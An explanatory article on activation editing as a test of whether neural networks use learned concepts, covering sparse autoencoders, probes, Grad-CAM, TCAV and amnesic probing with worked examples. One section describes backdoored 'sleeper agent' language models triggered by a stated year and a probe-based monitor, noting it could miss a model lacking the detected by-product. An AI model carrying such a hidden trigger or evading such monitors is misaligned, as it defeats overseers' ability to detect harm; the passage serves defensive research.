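# Activation editing as a test of whether a neural network uses a learned concept

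## What it means for a network to use a concept

Activation editing experiments test whether a concept that people can read from a neural network's internal activity, such as the colour of a bird or the truth of a sentence, affects what the network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, changes some of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation finish, and compares the result with the ordinary output.

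A network can represent a concept without using it to produce its output. Suppose a network names bird species from photographs, and a number inside it rises whenever a photograph contains blue feathers. Anyone who looks up that number can tell whether the bird is blue, but this does not show that the network uses colour to identify blue jays. A blue jay also has a crest, a black collar and white bars on its wings. The network might identify the species from those features alone, while the number for blue feathers has no effect on its output.

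In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) holds that part of a network represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Suppose a network rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can wrongly represent the word as a verb and that error can affect the network's judgment.

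### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation, and researchers treat it as a vector, h. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) worked with a bird classifier built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. The classifier cuts each photograph into small square patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for every patch at every layer.

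Harding splits such a network in two at h. The upstream part turns the input into h, and the downstream part turns h into the output. If h covers the whole layer, the downstream part receives no other information about the photograph, so blue plumage can affect the output only through its effect on h.

In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own neuron, or position in the list of activations. Some neurons do look like this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. But they also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they call such neurons polysemantic. Setting that neuron to zero to test what the network does without cat faces would also interfere with its response to cars.

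For this reason Olah and colleagues define a feature more generally as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The architecture fixes the coordinate axes, while training determines the feature directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the two need not match. A single axis can partly align with several meaningful directions.

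Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered a reason why they so often fail to match. They trained a very small network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Those directions overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but the confusion costs little when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Large networks have much more room for it: a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. On this picture an activation is a sum,

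h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present in the input.

This picture is a working hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that some concepts do not lie along straight directions. They also warn that a direction that works for a concept may be only one of several places where the network represents it. Most activation edits still assume that concepts are directions, because directions are easy to measure and change.

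### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. One way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. With the symbols changed to suit h, the version that Stevens and colleagues use consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(E(h − q) + p)

ĥ = Df + q

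The encoder first subtracts a fixed baseline vector, q, from h. The matrix E then computes one score for each feature, p shifts each score up or down, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result, f, is a long list of feature values, most of them zero. In the decoder, each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying D by f adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. Adding q back gives ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers, or 32 features per number.

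Training minimises the quantity

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

whose first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and whose second term is the sum of the feature values, with λ setting the balance between them. Without the second term the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features and none would mean much. Barez and colleagues add a practical detail: researchers usually hold the columns of D to length one, since otherwise training could shrink the values in f and lengthen the columns to compensate, which lowers the penalty and leaves the number of active features where it was.

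A person still has to name the features. Stevens and colleagues called one feature "blue feathers" because the image patches on which it took its highest values all showed blue feathers. The SAE's training objective does not include the species that the classifier outputs, so an SAE can recover a feature accurately, and people can label it correctly, whether or not the classifier's answer depends on it.

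The reconstruction is also imperfect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, worked with an SAE that left a normalised squared error of 0.21. If a researcher simply fed ĥ back into the network, the output might change because of this loss and not because of any edit. Stevens and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the error, e = h − ĥ, and adding it back after they change the feature values from f to f′. The new activation is then

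h′ = Df′ + q + e = h + D(f′ − f)

so that everything cancels except the change the researcher made. If only feature i changes, h moves along the direction dᵢ and nowhere else.

### A concept that is present and unused

A network small enough to work by hand shows how a concept can be perfectly readable and still do nothing. Let the activation contain two numbers, a and b, and let the rest of the network compute

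y = 2a + 0b

Suppose that a and b rise together in all the available data, so that the activation (a, b) is (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3), and the corresponding output y is 2, 4 or 6. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from activations. A probe given only b learns to multiply b by two and predicts y without error. But setting b to zero and rerunning the last step leaves the outputs at 2, 4 and 6, while setting a to zero instead makes them all 0.

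More data of the same kind would not help the probe. A probe with access to both numbers could put all its weight on a, all of it on b, or split it evenly, and every choice would fit equally well as long as the two weights add up to two. An activation in which a and b differ, such as (2, 0), would distinguish these possibilities, but the data contain none. The edit creates one, which lets the experiment distinguish them but also makes the network process a combination of numbers that no ordinary input produced.

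### What counts as an edit

An activation edit replaces h with another vector h′ and reruns the downstream part of the network with the weights unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the basic idea in terms of causal models. Each variable in a network has a rule that computes it from other variables, and an intervention replaces that rule with a constant while leaving every other rule unchanged. Features can share neurons, so fixing whole neurons would overwrite several features at once. The paper therefore also allows more general operations that turn an old rule into a new one.

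Researchers make four kinds of edit:

- Removal sets a feature to zero or to its average, or deletes its direction from the activation; with an SAE, setting feature i to zero gives h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ.
- Scaling multiplies the feature's present value by some factor, to turn it up or down.
- Addition puts in a chosen amount of the direction whatever the present value is, h′ = h + αd. (Scaling and addition together go by the name of steering.)
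- A swap runs the network on a second input and copies part of that activation into the first run.

To say how much an edit did, the researcher needs a number M that measures the output. For the bird classifier M could be the score for "blue jay". Barez and colleagues define the effect of editing a set of components S on an input x as the difference

s(S, x) = M(ordinary run) − M(run with S replaced)

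and average it over many inputs to get the effect on a behaviour, s(S, B).

Experiments on trained networks show the same gap as the toy example. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained an object with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches between images with different counts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying the activation of one object from a picture with two objects to the same place in a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary account, that by the final layers the network has stopped passing information from the patches to the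 separate summary vector that determines the answer. They tested only one network, on artificial images, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The middle-layer result also shows that a probe's poor accuracy does not prove that the network doesn't use an activation.

Tiwari and colleagues removed SAE features in a language model from Google's Gemma 2 family. The model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly, and a probe read truth from its activations. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True or False score was to it. The top 16 features on each list had only two in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random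 sets flipped 1%. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the shared features were chosen partly for the output's sensitivity to them. The probe-only features are more informative, because removing them shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as far as removing the shared set did but flipped far fewer answers.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

"Used" can mean several things, and Barez and colleagues give formulas for three of them. In all three, M measures performance on the behaviour B, and "replaced" means swapping the real values for reference values, such as zeros, averages or activations from another input.

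Necessity(S, B) = 1 − (average M with S replaced) ÷ (average M in the ordinary run)

Necessity is the share of the performance lost when S is removed. A value of 1 means no performance is left, and 0 means the network does just as well without S. In the toy example, with y as M and a reference value of zero, a has a necessity of 1 and b has a necessity of 0.

Sufficiency(S, B) = (average M with everything except S replaced) ÷ (average M in the ordinary run)

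Sufficiency is the share of the performance that S can produce alone. Here too, a scores 1 and b scores 0. In real networks, necessity and sufficiency scores often differ. For example, if either of two features is enough for the right answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random components of matched size, since any damage may lower performance.

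Specificity(S, B) = |s(S, B)| ÷ (sum of |s(S, B′)| over the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours)

Specificity is the share of an edit's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. Suppose the toy network has another output, z = a + b, which serves as a control. Setting a to zero lowers y by 4 on average and z by 2, so the specificity of a for y is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The score depends heavily on which controls the researcher includes. It also ignores the size of the effect, so an edit that barely changes the target and changes none of the controls scores a perfect 1.

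The result can also depend on M and the reference value. Suppose the researcher replaces a with its average, 2, instead of zero. The outputs become 4, 4 and 4. Two of the three are now wrong, but the average output is unchanged, so if M is y, the necessity of a is 0. If M is instead the share of correct outputs, it falls from 1 to one third, so the necessity of a is two thirds.

Researchers disagree about which evidence justifies saying that a network uses a concept. The most permissive view requires only locating the concept and reading it, either with a probe or with a heatmap such as Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions a score depends on. Others remove the concept and look for a loss of performance. Stevens and colleagues adjust one learned feature and watch the output. When they turned down "blue feathers", the predicted species changed. Advocates of swaps object that such edits can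 produce activations the network would never compute itself, so they trust only values taken from a run on another real input. The most demanding view requires a closed-loop check, in which researchers run the model again on the result of the edit.

These views differ on three questions. If an edit doesn't change the output, is the concept unused, or did another part of the network compensate? If the output does change, does the network normally work that way, or did the edit force it into a state that ordinary inputs never cause? And did the edit change only the concept the researcher named?

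## The view that locating and reading a concept is enough

A defensible version of this view is that many tasks don't require proof that a network uses a concept, and that when a task does, reading the concept is a good way to decide what to edit. Probes and heatmaps don't change a network's activations, and few researchers would claim that either provides this proof.

A large part of the argument is that editing takes much more computation. The sparse autoencoder that Stevens and colleagues trained for their bird classifier has 24,576 features. Measuring how the score for "blue jay" responds to a slight increase in each feature, one at a time, on 1,000 photographs would take more than 24 million reruns of the downstream network. A gradient, which lists the slopes of one output with respect to many numbers at once, gives the same information with one backward pass per photograph, or 1,000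 in all. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution methods, which credit an output to parts of the input, for triage, debugging and first audits, and probes for finding hypotheses that edits can then test.

Reading a concept with a probe also avoids a problem with editing, which may push the network into an unnatural state, because the probe works on activations that real inputs produced. And sometimes it only matters whether the information is present. A hospital that wants to share activations from a diagnostic network needs to know whether they reveal the patients' sex, regardless of whether the network uses sex in its diagnoses. If a probe can predict sex from the activations, then they reveal it, but if the probe fails, a more flexible one might still succeed.

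### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + c)

where h is the activation, W holds one weight for each number in h, c is a constant, and g turns the resulting score into a prediction, such as a probability. The researcher collects activations from labelled inputs and adjusts W and c until ŷ matches the labels as well as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

High accuracy sometimes reflects the power of the probe more than the content of the activations. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, may simply memorise which label goes with which word. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the network cannot have learned these labels, accuracy on the control task measures how much the probe can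 memorise. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complex probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and random labels with 90%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 92% and 60% has a selectivity of 32 points, which makes it better evidence despite its lower accuracy. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes and compare them with probes trained on random representations.

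But a control task cannot show what the rest of the network does with the information. In the toy network y = 2a + 0b, a probe on b could easily pass a control task even though b has no effect on y.

### A detector for sleeper agents

This gap does no harm for some purposes. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to behave harmfully. For example, a model might behave well if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly if it gave the year as 2024.

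The team did not need examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour to build the detector. They wrote pairs of short dialogues in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each dialogue and computed a direction,

u = (average h over the "yes" dialogues) − (average h over the "no" dialogues)

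For a new prompt, the detector multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in u and adds the products. It flags the prompt if the total is high. Barez and colleagues report that this score separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

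This result gives little reason to think that u in particular drives the model's harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the two kinds of prompt produced activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A monitor can work whether or not u drives the behaviour. It only has to raise an alarm at the right time, and it can do so by detecting a by-product of the harmful policy, as long as the two occur together.

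Another model, or the same model after more training, might produce the harmful behaviour without the by-product, and the detector would then miss it. Barez and colleagues accept probes as detectors, but they consider it improper to evaluate a model's safety from probe results alone. They also hold that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted edits to find out whether it is a false alarm.

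### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM shows where in an image the support for a class lies. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, set out the calculation, which has five steps:

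1. Run the network on the image and take the score s for one class, before the network converts its scores to probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to every number in every channel of a chosen layer, often the last convolutional one.
3. Average the gradient over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the results together.
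5. Set negative values to zero with a ReLU, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the small grid (upsampling) to lay it over the image.

In symbols, with P positions in each channel Aₖ,

αₖ = (1/P) × (sum over all positions of ∂s/∂Aₖ)

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Take two channels with four positions each, written row by row:

A₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]

Suppose the averaged gradients give the weights α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.25. The weighted sum is

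0.5A₁ − 0.25A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]

and the ReLU turns this into [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. After rescaling, the top-left value becomes 1, and upsampling spreads it over roughly the top-left quarter of the photograph. If A₁ responds to crests and A₂ to webbed feet, the map for "blue jay" marks the crest. The webbed foot at the bottom right counted against the class, but the ReLU removes it from the picture.

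### From a class score to a hidden feature

The same calculation works for any number inside the network. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) replaced the class score with φ, the activation of one feature from a sparse autoencoder, and called the result Grad-FAM. Each channel's weight becomes the average of ∂φ/∂Aₖ, so the map marks the regions that drive the feature instead of the class.

Flovik also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, because the features in this autoencoder can be negative or positive. If the numbers in the example above came from a hidden feature, the map would be [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Both corners would look equally bright, although one raised the feature's value and the other lowered it.

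One of Flovik's test photographs contained both a church and a golf ball. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, classified it as "church", and Grad-CAM marked mainly the tower. In the Grad-FAM maps, one feature responded to the church building, another to the tower and a third to the golf ball. So the network represented the golf ball even though it classified the picture as a church. Because Grad-FAM covers only the upstream part of the network, the maps don't show how much any of these features affected the classification. Flovik tested that separately by editing the network's weights.

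### TCAV and what a gradient establishes

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and others introduced in 2018, deals with the downstream part. The user supplies a concept as a set of example images, such as striped textures, along with a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector, v. TCAV then computes the slope of a class score s along that direction, known as the directional derivative:

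D = ∇s(h) · v = the limit of [s(h + εv) − s(h)] ÷ ε as ε shrinks to zero

If D is above zero for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score of stripes for "zebra" is 0.9. Flovik notes that such methods often depend on concepts that people chose in advance. The score also summarises a whole class, so it doesn't show where in any one image the concept appears.

Barez and colleagues place concept activation vectors among the methods that generally provide no causal evidence. That description fits v, which comes from an ordinary classifier, but D does provide some causal evidence. h + εv is an addition edit that uses a vanishingly small amount of the direction. A positive D therefore shows that a small enough push along v, with everything else in h unchanged, would raise the score.

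In the toy network, D is 2 along the direction of a and 0 along the direction of b, so the derivative shows that the network does not use b. The result still depends on finding the right direction. Because a and b rise together in the data, a classifier might produce a direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). D is about 1.4 along that direction, so b would appear to contribute to an effect that comes entirely from a.

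A gradient also holds only near the point where the researcher measures it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the effect of changes in a small neighbourhood of the input. Suppose y equals a up to a maximum of 1, and a is 3. Small changes in a then leave y at 1, which researchers call saturation, so the gradient is zero even though setting a to 0 would lower y to 0.

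The integrated gradients method deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual value, then multiplying that average by the length of the path. In this example the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which equals the change that removal would cause. When several quantities affect the output together, the method divides the total change among them, and one quantity's share may not match the effect of removing that quantity alone.

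### Maps that mark unused regions

A heatmap can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network. An edge detector uses no trained network, but it picks out the outline of a bird, and people may mistake this outline for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore devised two tests of whether a method's maps depend on what the network learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

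Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the data. In its tests, separate networks learned to identify one object or the other in images containing both, so a good map had to pick out the right one. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map could still mark the wrong places.

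Draelos and Carin showed that Grad-CAM marks the wrong places in some networks because it averages the gradient over positions. The weight of 0.5 in the worked example is an average of four gradients. These could be [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with all the sensitivity at the top left, where A₁ is active, or [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with all of it at the bottom right, where A₁ is zero. Grad-CAM draws the same map in both cases, even though the crest can contribute different amounts to the class score. Suppose the score is the sum of each activation multiplied by its own gradient, as it is (apart from a constant) when a single fully connected layer follows the channels. The crest then adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the score in the first case and 0 × 1 = 0 in the second.

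Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing the channels. They proved that for networks ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly the terms that sum to the class score, apart from the constant. In Grad-CAM's map of one photograph, a network appeared to have recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM's map showed that other parts of the image had also contributed. So Grad-CAM can omit regions that the network used, as well as highlight regions that it did not use.

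The two methods agree when a network averages each channel over all positions before its single final layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position in a channel. ResNet-18 has this design, so the objection does not apply to Grad-CAM maps for a class score at its last convolutional layer.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network that they knew could not use part of the image. They took VGG16, an older image classifier, removed its final pooling step, and cut the connections between the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in its last channels and the layers that choose the class. As a result, a strip 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still put the correct label among its top five guesses 87% of the time.

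They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the usable area and one in the strip. They made one set by combining existing photographs and another with image generators. Grad-CAM and several related methods marked a large portion of the dead strip. Almost all of these methods, but not HiResCAM, give each channel a single weight for the whole image, so if a filter matters at the top of the picture, they treat its responses everywhere else as important too.

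The paper also proves that, in a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM gives positive values on average to any part of the cut-off half that is not blank. This is unsurprising, because the weighted sum at each position in such a network is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive sums. The experiment on the trained network is better evidence. Because it relies on an artificial barrier, though, it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is in ordinary classifiers.

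### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Stevens and colleagues named a feature "blue feathers" after the image patches where its value was highest. Naming features this way can mislead in a vision transformer because the attention layers pass information between patches, so the activation at one patch may reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this with a version of CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. Their method, CaFE, traces each feature's activation backwards through the network and scores every image patch by its contribution. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor in one image, but the tracing pointed to spilled pills elsewhere. By their account, it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect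 open mouths, but it also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how often this happens. Mismatches between the place where a feature fired and the regions that drove it were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. So the usual way of naming features works for most of them, and the exceptions are concentrated in late layers, where features tend to be more abstract. The researchers identified the mismatches using their own judgement, which they acknowledge is subjective.

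They checked the maps with insertion tests. Starting from a blank image, they added patches in order of score and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster than when patches were ordered by where the feature fired. This shows that the chosen patches can activate the feature on a blank background. It is weaker evidence that the same patches activated it in the original photograph, since a few patches on a blank background are an unusual input.

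The same three researchers made more cautious claims a year later. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) changed the first word of the method's name from "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored", described its maps as attributional evidence and called the insertion test a proxy. Neither version of the method tests whether the feature affects the network's output.

### Which property counts

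Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks that behave alike also have heatmaps that highlight the same evidence, using human judgements of how authentic AI-generated images look. They froze six pretrained vision networks and trained a small network on top of each to predict average human ratings for 1,367 images. They repeated the training ten times per network, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the data.

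The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, and noise in the ratings limited the best possible score to about 0.82. The Grad-CAM maps were stable within one architecture, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 across the ten runs. Agreement between architectures was generally weak. A method that masks parts of the image and measures the change in the prediction gave correlations near zero for almost every pair of architectures.

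A map from one successful network is therefore poor evidence about another network, or about the people whose ratings these networks predict. The maps could still all be correct, because different networks may rely on different parts of an image. The stability within each architecture is also less informative than it seems, because the frozen part of the network was identical in all ten runs.

The two VGG networks in the study produced almost identical heatmaps from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.99, but they were not tracking authenticity as such. People's ratings of authenticity and of image quality were closely correlated, at 0.84. When Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings and the predictions that quality could explain, the correlation between what remained was 0.01 for one VGG network and 0.03 for the other. EfficientNetB3, which predicted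 the ratings slightly less well than either, kept a correlation of 0.20. The researchers needed the separate quality ratings to discover this, because a heatmap that marks a face does not show whether the face mattered because it looked real or because it was sharp.

The same ambiguity affects single features. Kim and colleagues describe one called "Three". Its maps marked three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The first map would also fit a feature for round objects, and only the other images suggested that the number mattered. Comparing images helps less when properties nearly always appear together. On a blue jay's wing, the blue colour, the white bars and the texture of the feathers occupy the same few patches, so a heatmap that marks the wing fits all three. To find out which one the classifier uses, a researcher has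 to change one and leave the other two alone.

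## The view that removing a concept shows whether it is used

If a bird classifier relies on blue feathers to recognise blue jays, deleting its representation of blue feathers should make it worse at recognising blue jays. It should still recognise crows as well as before, because crows have no blue feathers. A researcher who takes this view needs both results, because an edit that damaged the whole network could also make the classifier worse at recognising blue jays.

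*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, bases the argument on information theory. The output cannot carry more information about a concept than the activation it is computed from, so if an activation contains no information about blue feathers, the rest of the network cannot use that concept. It is difficult to remove all of this information without deleting anything else.

### Switching single units off and on

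Early experiments removed whole units, meaning single channels of a convolutional network. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). The generator in a GAN turns random numbers into a picture, in this case of a scene such as a church or conference room. An image generator suits this kind of test because anyone can see what else the edit changed in the picture.

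The team used a separate segmentation model, which labels every pixel with an object class, to find units that were active where a given object appeared. A match of this kind is only a correlation. To test for causation, they forced a set of units to zero in one run and to a fixed high value in another, and computed

effect = (average amount of the object with the units on) − (average amount with the units off)

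For each type of object in conference rooms, Bau and colleagues searched for the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, with the largest effect on that object. Switching off the 20 units for people removed most of the people from the generated scenes, and the same method worked for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. They suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Other units may also have still been able to produce the chairs.

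Switching units on gave equally uneven results. Activating 20 door units at a chosen spot on a building, especially where there was already a window, produced a door that matched the building in size and style. The same edit in the sky or on a tree produced no door. So these units can cause a door to appear, but only if the surrounding context is suitable when later layers process it.

The paper also includes an early example of a random control. The researchers identified 20 units by eye that were active where pictures had visible flaws, and switched them off. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, on which lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units they removed.

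Two years later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on VGG-16, a classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much each removal hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four units whose removal did the most damage responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

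Removing those four units together lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 units instead left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7% but lowered accuracy over all classes to 2.1%. Measured by accuracy above chance, the 20 units have a necessity of 0.89 and a sufficiency of 0.88 for ski resorts. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

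This is strong evidence that the network uses these units to identify ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it uses the concept of snow. The researchers ranked the units on training images by how much damage removing them caused, then measured the damage on new images. They named the units separately, by comparing them with the segmentation model's labels, and the match could be loose. A unit labelled "airplane" overlapped with actual airplanes by only 9% (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). A unit named "snow" may also respond to other things that help identify a ski resort.

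### Amnesic probing

Removing units works only if a few units carry the concept. When many neurons share it, a researcher has to remove a direction instead, and a probe can find one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
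4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it performs its task.

The first three steps are an existing algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed to remove information such as gender from a model's representations. For a probe with a single direction w, each deletion is the projection

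h̃ = h − [(h · w) ÷ ‖w‖²] w

Take h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). Then h · w = 3 and ‖w‖² = 1, so

h̃ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

The probe now reads 0 for every input. If the model's output is the sum of the two coordinates, it falls from 7 to 4, which suggests that the model used the property. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, it would stay at 4.

The toy network y = 2a + 0b shows why the algorithm repeats the first two steps. Because a and b always rise together, the first probe may read b. Deleting b leaves y unchanged, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the network doesn't use the property. A second probe finds the same information in a, and deleting a sets y to 0. But the two deletions have now erased the entire activation, including anything else stored there.

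INLP also removes only what a linear probe can detect. In an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear classifier could at first distinguish the vectors of male-associated and female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network was still 85.0% accurate. The later layers of a deep network are also nonlinear, so they might recover a property that INLP has supposedly removed.

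### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a language model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words. They edited its final activations, just before it chooses a word, and tested six grammatical and semantic properties:

- coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb
- fine-grained parts of speech
- dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object
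- named-entity labels, which mark names of people, places and so on
- the start of a phrase
- the end of a phrase

They added two controls. The random control deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The add-back control attaches the correct label to each edited activation as 32 extra numbers and retrains the last step of the model to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage.

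In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After add-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
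| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the first four properties matter for predicting words. The evidence is good for parts of speech, where removing the property lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, but poor for dependency labels. Removing those labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, and adding the labels back did not fully restore it.

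The add-back scores are also inflated, because this control includes extra training. When the researchers attached the labels to unedited activations and retrained in the same way, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original.

Probe accuracy did not predict how important a property was to BERT's predictions. Dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them caused the largest drop in BERT's accuracy. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the size of the drop was close to zero, though six properties are too few to establish that no correlation exists. The result for phrase boundaries is more persuasive, because a probe could identify them with about 84% accuracy, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions.

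That result depends on the setting. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered its score by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them at the end. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance never proves that information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer another way.

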